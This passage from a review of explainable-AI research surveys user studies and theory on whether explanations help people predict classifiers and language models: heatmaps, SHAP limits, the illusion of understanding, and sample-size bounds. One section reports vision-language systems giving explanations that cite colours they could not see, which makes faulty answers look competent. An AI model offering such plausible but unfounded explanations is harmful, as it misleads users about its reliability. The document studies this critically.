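| Huskies and wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background | 1.06–1.34 | 3 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 1.05–1.13 | 3 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes, with many errors | 0.90–1.00 | None |

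Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which regions of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those regions. A mark on the snow behind a wolf is easy to interpret, but a mark on a fox's ear could refer to the ear's shape, size or colour, and the two fox species look alike. In support of this, heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more similar.

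The researchers also checked whether a deletion test, like the one van der Linden and colleagues used for words, could predict which heatmaps would be useful to people. Heatmaps that did well on this test were no more useful than others, and may have been slightly less useful. Three tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that automatic measures can't replace tests with people.

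### VisionLogic

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to show people what the classifier detects in an image as well as where. Their method finds a small set of the network's internal features that is enough to reproduce its prediction. It then blurs parts of the image to find a region that each feature depends on, and shows users the object or part in that region. By looking at the same feature in many images, users may recognise a concept, such as a bird's beak.

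The researchers followed Colin and colleagues' design with 465 participants and compared VisionLogic with two older methods that look for concepts, ACE and CRAFT. The table shows accuracy in the last of the three rounds, and its final column gives VisionLogic's overall utility.

| Task | No explanation | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic | Utility of VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 70.3% | 74.6% | 65.3% | 91.0% | 1.25 |
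| Otter or beaver | 92.2% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 99.2% | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 84.1% | 76.2% | 76.8% | 82.9% | 0.98 |

The result for huskies and wolves is among the clearest evidence that explained examples can teach people to predict a classifier. Participants had no explanations during the test, and VisionLogic still did significantly better than every alternative, including no explanation (p = 0.03). For otters and beavers, the researchers report a significant advantage over ACE and CRAFT but not over having no explanation. People without explanations already scored over 90%, which left little room for improvement.

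As in the earlier experiment, no method helped with the foxes. But people without explanations scored 84% to 89% on this task, compared with about 60% in Colin and colleagues' version, so the two tests differed in difficulty.

### Adding local explanations to global ones

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) compares global explanations with a combination of global and local ones. Its method scores how much a concept, such as "striped" or "horse shape", contributes to a network's prediction. The average score over many images gives a global explanation.

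In one study, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners predicted whether a network would label each of 40 images as a zebra. All participants received basic facts about the network, some training images and three sample predictions.

| Accuracy | No explanation (27 people) | Global (28 people) | Global and local (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Network right | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
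| Network wrong | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| People disagreed about the image | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Adding local explanations raised accuracy significantly, to 0.82. But these explanations were for the test images themselves, so participants could partly read the answer from them. For example, one image showed a cross between a donkey and a zebra. All its concept scores were zero, a strong hint that the network had not predicted "zebra", and it had not. The experiment shows that people can interpret concept scores, but not that they learned how the network treats images in general. To test that, the researchers would have had to show participants explanations of other images, then test them without explanations.

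The group with only global explanations had no such hints, and did no better than the group without explanations. Schrouff and colleagues point out that many of the images were unusual cases, where general information may not help much. Some participants in the third group said they had used the global scores to decide how much weight to give each local score, so the two kinds of explanation may work better together. The study had no group with only local explanations, so it could not show how much the global ones added.

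### Better descriptions without better predictions

Im and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people with machine learning experience make practical decisions about image classifiers. In one task, participants chose which of two classifiers was more likely to be right about an image. Both were supposed to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. In the other task, a counterfactual test, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a classifier's answer.

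There were 43 participants in seven groups. One group saw no explanations, and each of the other six saw one of three kinds of heatmap, either only while studying the 32 examples or during the test as well. Two kinds came from standard methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. The researchers designed the third, which they called an oracle, to point to the correct answer by simple rules.

| | Choosing a classifier | Predicting the effect of blurring |
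|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| Standard heatmaps, examples only | 68.6–80.0% | 63.1–65.3% |
| Standard heatmaps, examples and test | 48.9–66.7% | 58.3–63.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without explanations after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. With about six people in each group, the study could have detected only large effects. Still, even the oracle did not lead to a clear improvement when participants could see it during the test.

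Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the classifiers. Only the oracle made these descriptions more accurate, and only in the first task, although Im and colleagues report the improvement for explanations in general. In that task, 41.7% of people with the oracle mentioned that one classifier responded to cars, compared with 16.7% of people without explanations and 12.5% of those with standard heatmaps. In the blurring task, the simplest pattern was that blurring never changed a negative prediction. This was mentioned by 83.3% of people without explanations but only 12.5% of those with standard heatmaps. One person with standard heatmaps instead described the classifier as looking for streaks of similar colour. The heatmaps may have drawn attention away from a pattern that was easy to see in the predictions alone.

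### Predicting language models from their answers

People who use a language model also have to generalise from a few answers to many others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. In a standard simulation test, participants would instead predict the answer itself.

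The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates because they saw no connection between the two. The revisions they did make were fairly regular. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from the text of the two questions whether a person would change their estimate, and it achieved an AUC of 0.81.

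They then used BERT to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight language models. Let y be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if not, and let b be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will. The score for one question is:

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

A higher α gives more weight to recognising the model's errors. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only if they believe its probability of being right is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table gives average scores for four of the models, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

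| Model | Score for a 50% threshold | Score for a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when errors mattered little, but lowest when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a few good answers from a capable model can make people too confident about the rest. In one of their examples, Llama-2 kept track of the players' positions in a story about a football match but failed on an almost identical story. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second story right.

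However, the differences at the 99% threshold are very small, and the scores rely on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. The models are also several generations old. Participants saw only one answer before revising their estimates, so the study can't show whether seeing many answers would correct their overconfidence.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a counterfactual test with GPT-4. They showed 28 people a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. Accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and 63.4% with it. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

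Explanations helped participants predict GPT-4's answers when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. In one case, GPT-4 mentioned a programme that provides free school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict its answer to a related question. In another, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, although this detail did not determine its answer.

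The result also depends on how researchers alter the questions. Explanations raised accuracy by six percentage points when the new question included extra background facts, but lowered it by two points when GPT-3.5 had written the new question. Each type had only 100 questions, so these differences amount to a few answers.

Because tests with people are slow and expensive, some researchers use a model in place of the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a second model, with the same design as the original, to predict the original's outputs with the help of explanations. Results from such tests may not apply to people. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model acting as the reader made the same yes/no prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in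 this role can bypass the explanations. For example, a model might instead predict the output from how similar models tend to answer.

### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

Someone can predict a classifier's outputs without knowing its reasons. For example, in the bank's files where a high income always goes with a clean record, the rule "guarantor or high income" predicts every decision but leaves out the payment record. Similarly, Hong and Roth point out that an explanation can improve people's predictions of a language model's answers even if it does not describe how the model reached them.

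Colin and colleagues argue that people understand the rules a model uses if they can apply them to predict its output correctly. A claim about a classifier's reasons normally has consequences for its predictions. If the bank uses the payment record, changing that record must change the decision for some applicant. Someone who claims to know the bank's reasons but can't predict any such change has given no sign of understanding them.

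The reply is convincing but limited, and it suggests how to improve the tests. Researchers should include cases for which plausible accounts of the classifier imply different predictions, such as an applicant with a high income, missed payments and no guarantor, even if these cases are rare in practice.

No set of test cases can distinguish two classifiers that give the same output for every possible input. For example, two banks might make identical decisions even if one checks for a guarantor first and the other checks last. The order makes no difference to an applicant, but an engineer who wants to change the program could need to know it, and being able to predict the outputs doesn't reveal it.

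A reader with a low score can still have learned something useful. Someone who has learned only that a classifier relies on snow may predict its output poorly on photos without snow, but could still tell the developers what to fix. Questions specifically about snow would detect this knowledge, which an average score over all photos might miss.

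## When readers believe they understand more than they do

People decide when to stop studying a classifier, and how far to rely on it, partly by how well they think they understand it. A simulation test would show how well they can predict its outputs, but most users never take one and have only their own impression to judge by. People often overestimate their understanding, even after looking at many predictions.

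### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they can explain how something works until they try. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

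People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain the items. People also overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. Some of the high first ratings may therefore come from people answering an easier question. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) lists other possible causes. People may notice the visible parts of a device and overlook the hidden ones, or they may count information they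 could look up as something they already know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get.

A classifier's visible parts are its features. Someone who knows that the bank checks income, payment record and guarantors can name every feature the loan classifier uses. But three yes/no features allow 256 different classifiers, so this person may still know very little about its decisions.

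A drop in people's ratings of their own understanding doesn't prove that their first ratings were too high. Meyers and colleagues asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and for the five they hadn't, so failing to explain one thing may lower people's confidence in general. Meyers and colleagues add that people often give lower ratings the second time even if nothing has happened in between. To find out whether people overrate their understanding, researchers also need to test what those people know.

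### An experiment with a table of loan requests

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of understanding in people who were trying to work out a classifier's general behaviour from many local explanations. The classifier was a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote. It used seven features to estimate the risk that a borrower would miss a payment.

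Participants saw a spreadsheet with 16 loan requests and the predicted risk for each. The researchers had drawn four requests from each cell of the confusion matrix. The colour of each entry showed its SHAP attribution, with red for entries that raised the predicted risk, blue for those that lowered it, and darker shades for larger effects. Participants could sort the table, draw another 16 requests, or make up a request and see its prediction.

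Forty people recruited through a university did the study on a video call with a researcher. Another 107, all crowd workers with degrees, did it alone. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. The study had five stages:

1. The crowd workers spent five minutes with a table of predictions that had no explanations. The supervised group skipped this stage.
2. Everyone explored the table with explanations for up to ten minutes.
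3. They wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model makes its predictions in general.
4. They answered eight questions about what the model would predict.
5. They saw their score, with the model's predictions and the SHAP explanations for the test cases.

After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the features and what the model predicts, and a 4 meant they understood which features matter more than others. A 7 meant they also understood the effects of individual values and how features interact.

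| Average rating after | Supervised group | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down their understanding | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 25 of the 40 supervised participants and 77 of the 107 crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the table. Being asked to rate themselves again probably doesn't explain the drop by itself, because the crowd workers' average hardly changed until they saw their results.

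Six of the eight questions asked which of five ranges, such as 0–20%, the predicted risk for a request would fall into. The other two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. The supervised group answered 2.85 questions correctly on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Both groups did significantly better than chance, so they had learned something about the model. But after seeing at least 16 explained predictions, they got only about one more question right than random guessing would.

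These scores don't show exactly how much people overrated themselves. The test was strict, and someone who knew which features mattered most (a rating of 4) could still put many requests in the wrong range. Participants may have lowered their ratings partly because they had expected an easier test. Comparing the two groups gives clearer evidence of overconfidence. The crowd workers explored the explanations for an average of 3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8 for the supervised group. The crowd workers were also further from the correct answers, yet more confident in their own.

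The crowd workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 when they had seen only predictions, so the explanations were not the only source of this confidence. Adding explanations raised the average by 0.42 points. Nobody took the test without having seen explanations, so the study can't show whether this increase reflected better understanding.

### How participants built a general picture

Six people in the supervised group thought aloud as they explored the table. They used the colours to get an overview and looked for entries that broke the pattern. One searched column by column for "global heuristics that always apply". Another kept sorting the table and drawing new requests, and soon decided that credit history alone determined the prediction. After several more draws, he found a request that contradicted this.

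Exceptions like this one guided most of the participants' reasoning. When they found one, they often copied the request into the editor and changed one value at a time, or compared it with another request. These are sound methods, and all six participants realised that the features interacted. But they often misjudged how much the interactions mattered, and some struggled to decide whether an exception should change their general view.

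Participants also simplified what they had seen so they could remember it. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, but missed that gender also affected those predictions. Others assumed that increasing a feature's value would always push the prediction in the same direction. When they found that the number of dependents did not work this way, they called the model illogical instead of revising their assumption.

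Some participants wanted the table to group similar requests in which the same combination of values had a consistent effect. Two wanted to sort requests by their SHAP attributions. Either feature would have saved participants from finding and remembering the patterns themselves, but Chromik and colleagues tested neither.

### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also become overconfident by drawing conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people and two simple classifiers that predicted health risks. They chose models whose workings are fully visible so they could be sure the explanations were accurate.

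Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each one as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement but not the other. For example, a chart of global feature importance shows whether glucose is the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Correct on statements it settled |
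|---|---|
| Map of predictions for different values of two features | 85% |
| Global feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual (a small change that alters the prediction) | 53% |
| The model itself, as a formula or a tree | 50% |

People were best at recognising that an explanation did not show whether a statement was true when they were given counterfactuals, but even then only 39% did so. They did significantly worse with the other three kinds of explanation. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four. People who understood more of what the explanations showed were not significantly better at recognising what the explanations left out.

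People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. With feature importance and with the model itself, people who judged a statement true or false when they didn't have enough information to tell were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations are more likely to mislead people when they are easy to understand. The evidence is limited because the study covered only four kinds of explanation, each with its own statements, and some statements may have been harder than others. The model itself doesn't fit the pattern, because it was the hardest to understand but people misread it more often than they misread counterfactuals. Participants could also have used general knowledge to judge some statements, such as the one about body mass index. The study gives stronger evidence that people rarely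 say they can't tell.

### Adding explanations without correcting the misreading

If people draw unsupported conclusions because information is missing, supplying it might help. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first tried this in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. The participants studied a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They saw one applicant's score explained with SHAP attributions, a counterfactual, and a set of ICE curves. An ICE (individual conditional expectation) curve shows how the prediction for one instance changes as one feature varies and the others stay the same.

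Participants generally understood what each explanation showed directly. When the researchers asked about something the explanation didn't show, participants seldom said that the answer was missing. Instead, they made assumptions that let them work one out.

| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP attributions | The sign of a feature's attribution shows which way to change it | 4 of 9 |
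| Counterfactual | The features that need to change are the most important ones | 7 of 9 |
| ICE curves | The shape of the curves shows which features are most important | 9 of 9 |
| ICE curves | The same trends apply to other applicants | 9 of 9 |

A feature's attribution can mislead readers who use it to predict the effect of changing that feature. In the loan classifier, finding a guarantor would not raise applicant 2's output, even though the missing guarantor has an attribution of −5/24. Applicant 1 has a guarantor and the same income and payment record, and gets the same output.

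The researchers then showed participants all three explanations together in a dashboard. It contained the answer to every question, but it did not reliably correct people's mistakes. They tended to keep using their favourite explanation and treat the others as confirmation, or ignore those that didn't fit. One participant had ranked the features by their ICE curves, then took a similar ranking in the SHAP attributions as proof that the method worked. A chatbot that answered questions with further explanations often did not correct the misreadings either, because it did not tell people why they could not answer the question from their original explanation.

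Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi built a chatbot that tells people when an explanation can't answer their question and gives them one that can. For example, if someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature matters most, the chatbot first explains that the curve can't show this, then provides an explanation that does. They tested it online with 316 people, who studied either SHAP attributions or ICE curves for two applicants. One group saw only the explanation, with a short note about what it shows. A second group also had a limited chatbot, which explained why the current explanation couldn't answer a question but didn't supply a new one. The third group had the full chatbot.

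All participants then answered, without the chatbot, ten questions about explanations for two new applicants. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

| | SHAP attributions | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot states the limits and adds the missing explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

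These improvements are large, and all the differences between groups were significant. They don't seem to come simply from people choosing "cannot tell" more often, because participants who had used the full chatbot also did better on the questions they could answer from the explanation. For SHAP attributions, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%.

Both chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without a chatbot, which may account for some of their advantage. Extra time can't explain why the group with the full chatbot did better than the group with the limited one, since the two took almost equally long. No group received the missing explanation without a statement of the limits, so only the nine interviews suggest that the explanation alone would not be enough. The online study also tested whether people understood the explanations, not whether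 they could predict the classifier's output.

### Data scientists and interpretability tools

People who build models can overrate their understanding too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave a dataset, a model that predicted income, and charts from an interpretability tool to 11 people who worked in machine learning at a large technology company. Five used SHAP, and six used a tool for models that add up a separate effect for each feature.

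The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four participants noticed anything suspicious about it. One saw the jump but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants identified an average of 2.5 out of six problems, some planted and some more general, but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

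Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Each chart had an axis for the size of a feature's effect, and the researchers asked participants what it represented. Between 2% and 6% described it accurately, depending on the chart, and about half did not understand it at all. About half of the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real charts, but they rated it just as ready for deployment.

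The survey also had some encouraging results. People who read the charts more accurately were more confident that they understood them (a correlation of 0.49), so participants' confidence had some basis. More experienced participants read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. The questions were mainly about the charts, and someone who can't define a SHAP value may still have a fair idea of which features matter.

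### Explanations that make a faulty system look competent

Plain-language explanations don't require reading charts, but they can mislead readers in another way. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) studied AI systems that answer questions about images and explain their answers. They gave the systems some images in greyscale but showed participants the colour versions. They used only questions that the systems answered correctly with colour and incorrectly without it.

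The explanations could have revealed the fault, but they often mentioned colours that the system could not detect. For example, a system given a greyscale photo of a summer scene answered that the season was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had presumably inferred the colour from the context.

Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. Both groups rated the systems' abilities from 1 to 5. For the greyscale images, the average rating for recognising colours ranged from 1.69 to 1.84 without explanations and from 1.93 to 2.36 with them, depending on the system and the type of image. Ratings for overall competence and the other abilities were also higher with explanations, although every answer was wrong.

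The ratings remained low, so the explanations did not convince people that the systems worked well. Participants also rated each answer separately and saw a mixture of systems, with and without colour, so they had little chance to notice that one system kept making the same kind of mistake. They might have noticed if they had looked at many of its answers together.

### Checking one's own understanding

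These studies suggest that readers can start checking their understanding by writing down what they think the classifier does, in terms specific enough to be wrong, like the scored rules in ExSum. In the experiment by Chromik and colleagues, writing lowered ratings significantly only in the supervised group, whose members spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 for the crowd workers. A quick summary may be too vague to show readers what they don't understand.

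The next step is for readers to predict the classifier's output for new instances and note how confident they are in each prediction. They then need to see their results. Ratings did not fall significantly in either group after the prediction questions alone, but they fell in both groups after people saw how they had done.

The reader in the earlier example believes that the bank approves only applicants with a high income and a clean record, and so is right about just one of applicants 3, 5, 7 and 8. If the reader's average confidence in these four predictions was 80%, compared with an accuracy of 25%, the reader was overconfident by 55 percentage points. The three applicants the reader got wrong, 3, 5 and 7, all have a guarantor, which the reader's rule leaves out. After correcting the rule, the reader would need new cases to test it.

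Most of Chromik and colleagues' participants (85% of the supervised group and 69% of the crowd workers) agreed the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. However, the researchers did not test them again, so it is unclear whether they learned to predict the model better. One participant thought he would understand it much better if he could repeat the task.

Designers can help by stating what an explanation leaves out. Stating only what it shows isn't enough, because participants without a chatbot in the 2026 study had a note like that and still missed most of the limits. For the loan classifier, a more useful note beside applicant 2's attributions would read, "These numbers apply only to this applicant. They do not show what would happen if an answer changed, or how the same answer affects other people." The display could also link to the decisions on applicants 1, 4 and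 6, which show what happens when each of applicant 2's answers changes.

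## How many instances are enough

A dozen random instances may be enough to notice a common pattern in a classifier's predictions, but they will often miss a rare one. The chance that a random sample includes a pattern can be calculated from the sample size and how often the pattern occurs. Theoretical work has also examined how much explanations add to predictions, how much data it takes to check explanations, and how hard they are to compute.

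### Random samples

Suppose a behaviour, such as relying on a copyright tag, affects a share p of all instances. A random instance is unaffected with probability 1 − p, so n random instances are all unaffected with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Share of instances affected | Chance that 16 random instances miss it | Instances needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 14 |
| 5% | 44% | 59 |
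| 1% | 85% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Readers may dismiss a single example as a one-off. If a behaviour affects 5% of instances, a reader needs to inspect 93 instances to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice. The reader also has to recognise the pattern, which most students in the husky experiment failed to do from the photos and predictions alone.

The same formula helps to test a rule. If a rule fails for a share p of instances, the probability that it holds in all of n random instances is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the p that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. A rule that holds in 30 random instances may therefore still fail in up to about 10% of cases, and lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 instances with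 no exceptions. A single exception among the 30 raises the limit to about 15%.

Only instances that the rule covers count towards n. If half of all applicants have a guarantor, 30 random applicants provide about 15 tests of a rule about guarantors, so the limit is nearly 20%.

### When these figures are wrong

The calculation assumes a random sample. Suppose all eight combinations of income, record and guarantor are equally common, and the rule "approve only if income is high and the record is clean" fails for three applicants in eight. If a reader checks the rule on 30 applicants without guarantors, it will hold every time, and the calculation will wrongly limit its failure rate to 10%. Any sample not chosen at random has this problem, including confident cases, errors and the output of submodular pick. If the sample contains a fixed number of random cases from each cell of the confusion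 matrix, the reader can calculate a failure rate for each cell and weight it by the cell's real share.

The figures are also too optimistic when the reader formed the rule on the same instances. A rule that fails in 10% of cases has a 4% chance of holding in all of 30 random instances. But someone looking for patterns may in effect try 100 rules. If each fails in 10% of cases, independently of the others, the chance that at least one holds in all 30 is about 99%. To be 95% sure that no such rule holds in every instance, the reader would need 73 instances, instead of the 29 needed for a single rule.

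People rarely know how many patterns they have considered. At the extreme, a reader willing to accept any rule about 20 yes/no features would need almost seven million instances by this calculation, although only about a million distinct applications are possible. Testing the rule on fresh instances is much easier. The limit of 3/n then applies, with n counting only the fresh instances, however the reader arrived at the rule.

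Finally, the population in use may differ from the one sampled. The rule about income and record fails only for people with guarantors, so if that group becomes five times as common, the failures do too. Reporting failure rates separately for groups whose share might change makes such increases easier to predict.

### What explanations add to predictions

These calculations use only predictions. Günther and colleagues prove that, for complicated classifiers, explanations may add no certain knowledge about other instances, so adding an explanation to each instance may not reduce the number needed. The earlier result about a single SHAP explanation extends to any finite number of explanations.

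The proof is easiest to follow for gradients, which show how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Any model that matches the classifier's predictions on the explained instances can be adjusted in a tiny region around each one until its gradients match the explanations too. If the regions are small enough, they contain none of the other instances in a given sample, so the model's predictions for those instances stay the same. This works even for a thousand explanations, with one small adjustment for each. The explanations therefore rule out no pattern of predictions on the sample that the predictions on the explained instances had left possible.

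The table shows when this happens for four kinds of explanation, assuming numerical features.

| Explanation | Adds nothing for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions in general | Functions whose gradient is limited and can't change too quickly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor rule | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
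| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and continuous functions, if a closer one may exist | Trees of limited depth, or all these functions if it is the closest possible |

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a classifier can have useful local explanations for all instances only if it is already simple. They prove one version of this for tabular data.

However, the theorems concern what a reader can rule out with certainty. The researchers leave what many explanations make probable to future work. Predictions alone, on a fresh random sample, already support a probabilistic conclusion. The 3/n limit holds no matter how complicated the classifier is, because it concerns how often a rule fails and doesn't identify the instances where it fails.

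In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) look at more specific questions, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. For SHAP, completeness is the local accuracy described earlier. Linearity means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the instance.

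A model with one feature shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose it scores applicants by income, gives one applicant 0.6, and would give that applicant a slightly higher score for a slightly higher income. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal 0.6 minus the average score. The attribution is +0.2 if the average is 0.4, but −0.2 if people with very different incomes score high enough to bring the average to 0.8. Yet a small raise would increase the applicant's score by the same amount in both cases.

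More generally, the researchers prove that any behaviour near an instance can occur with any attribution. Their proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously, that the reference data include values outside the instance's neighbourhood, and that the model is flexible enough to behave differently there. If a reader uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, the lowest success rates for each behaviour across all such models add up to at most 100%, the same total as for a coin toss.

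The alternative is to change the feature and look at the new prediction. Suppose the output can't change more than L times as fast as the feature, and the reader tries n random changes of up to δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test of this kind detects an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

The chance of detection has the same form as the chance of seeing a rare behaviour. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, changing one feature five times gives a 92% chance of detection. When ten features may have to change together, the researchers estimate that it takes about 20,000 evaluations to raise the chance above 90%.

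### When even the whole population is too small

Developers often discard features that have a low mean absolute SHAP attribution over a dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can be a mistake even if the dataset covers the whole population, because a feature can have an attribution of zero for every instance and still affect the predictions.

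For example, a model might score applicants by age and income as follows. Only the four combinations in bold occur in practice, all equally often.

| | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 1 | **1/2** | 0 |
| Middle-aged | **1/3** | 1/2 | **2/3** |
| Old | 1 | **1/2** | 0 |

A high income doubles a middle-aged applicant's score from 1/3 to 2/3, but the most widely used version of SHAP gives income an attribution of zero for all four real applicants. This version fills in unknown features with values from other applicants, which creates combinations that never occur. For the middle-aged applicant with a high income, adding income before age lowers the average score from 1/2 to 1/3, because the average now includes imaginary young and old applicants with high incomes, who score 0. Adding income after age raises the average from 1/2 to 2/3, so the two changes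 cancel out.

The remedy is to shuffle each column separately before computing attributions, so that the explained instances include unusual combinations of feature values. For instance, a young applicant with a high income has an attribution of −1/3 for income. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's attribution is zero for all such combinations, the model doesn't depend on that feature for any of them. They also show that a small average attribution limits the effect of removing the feature. A large average is harder to interpret because it may come from combinations that no real applicant has.

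### Checking explanations from outside

Readers may also want to check whether the explanations they receive are accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor who knows only the decisions and explanations for a random set of instances. The auditor might be a group of job applicants who pool what a company has told them. Each explanation consists of a region around an instance and a simple rule for that region. The auditor wants to estimate how many of these rules are wrong for more than a chosen share of the instances in their region.

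Testing a region's rule requires other instances from that region. If a region contains one applicant in 1,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 random applicants to get 30 tests of its rule. Pooling a few tests from each of many regions doesn't always remove the need for so many applicants. The researchers construct classifiers that differ in how many of their explanations are bad, but look the same to anyone who sees only a few instances from each region.

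One theorem shows that the number of instances needed can grow almost in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With fewer instances, for every auditing method there is a classifier whose explanations it will misjudge at least a third of the time. The theorem assumes that the auditor wants a fairly precise estimate, that λ is small, and that the data aren't concentrated on a few exact values. A matching result shows that about 1/λ instances, multiplied by a factor for the required precision, are enough if the auditor splits the data in two and checks the explanations for one half against the decisions in the other.

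The regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier separates the middle sphere from the other two. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction 3^(1 − d) of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one instance in a billion.

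Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders often can't verify such explanations, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. An auditor who could submit made-up applications could test a small region directly. Their framework does not cover SHAP, because SHAP attributions do not come with a region. General rules are easier to check. A rule that applies to everyone has a region containing the whole population, so 30 random instances provide 30 tests.

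### The cost of computing an explanation

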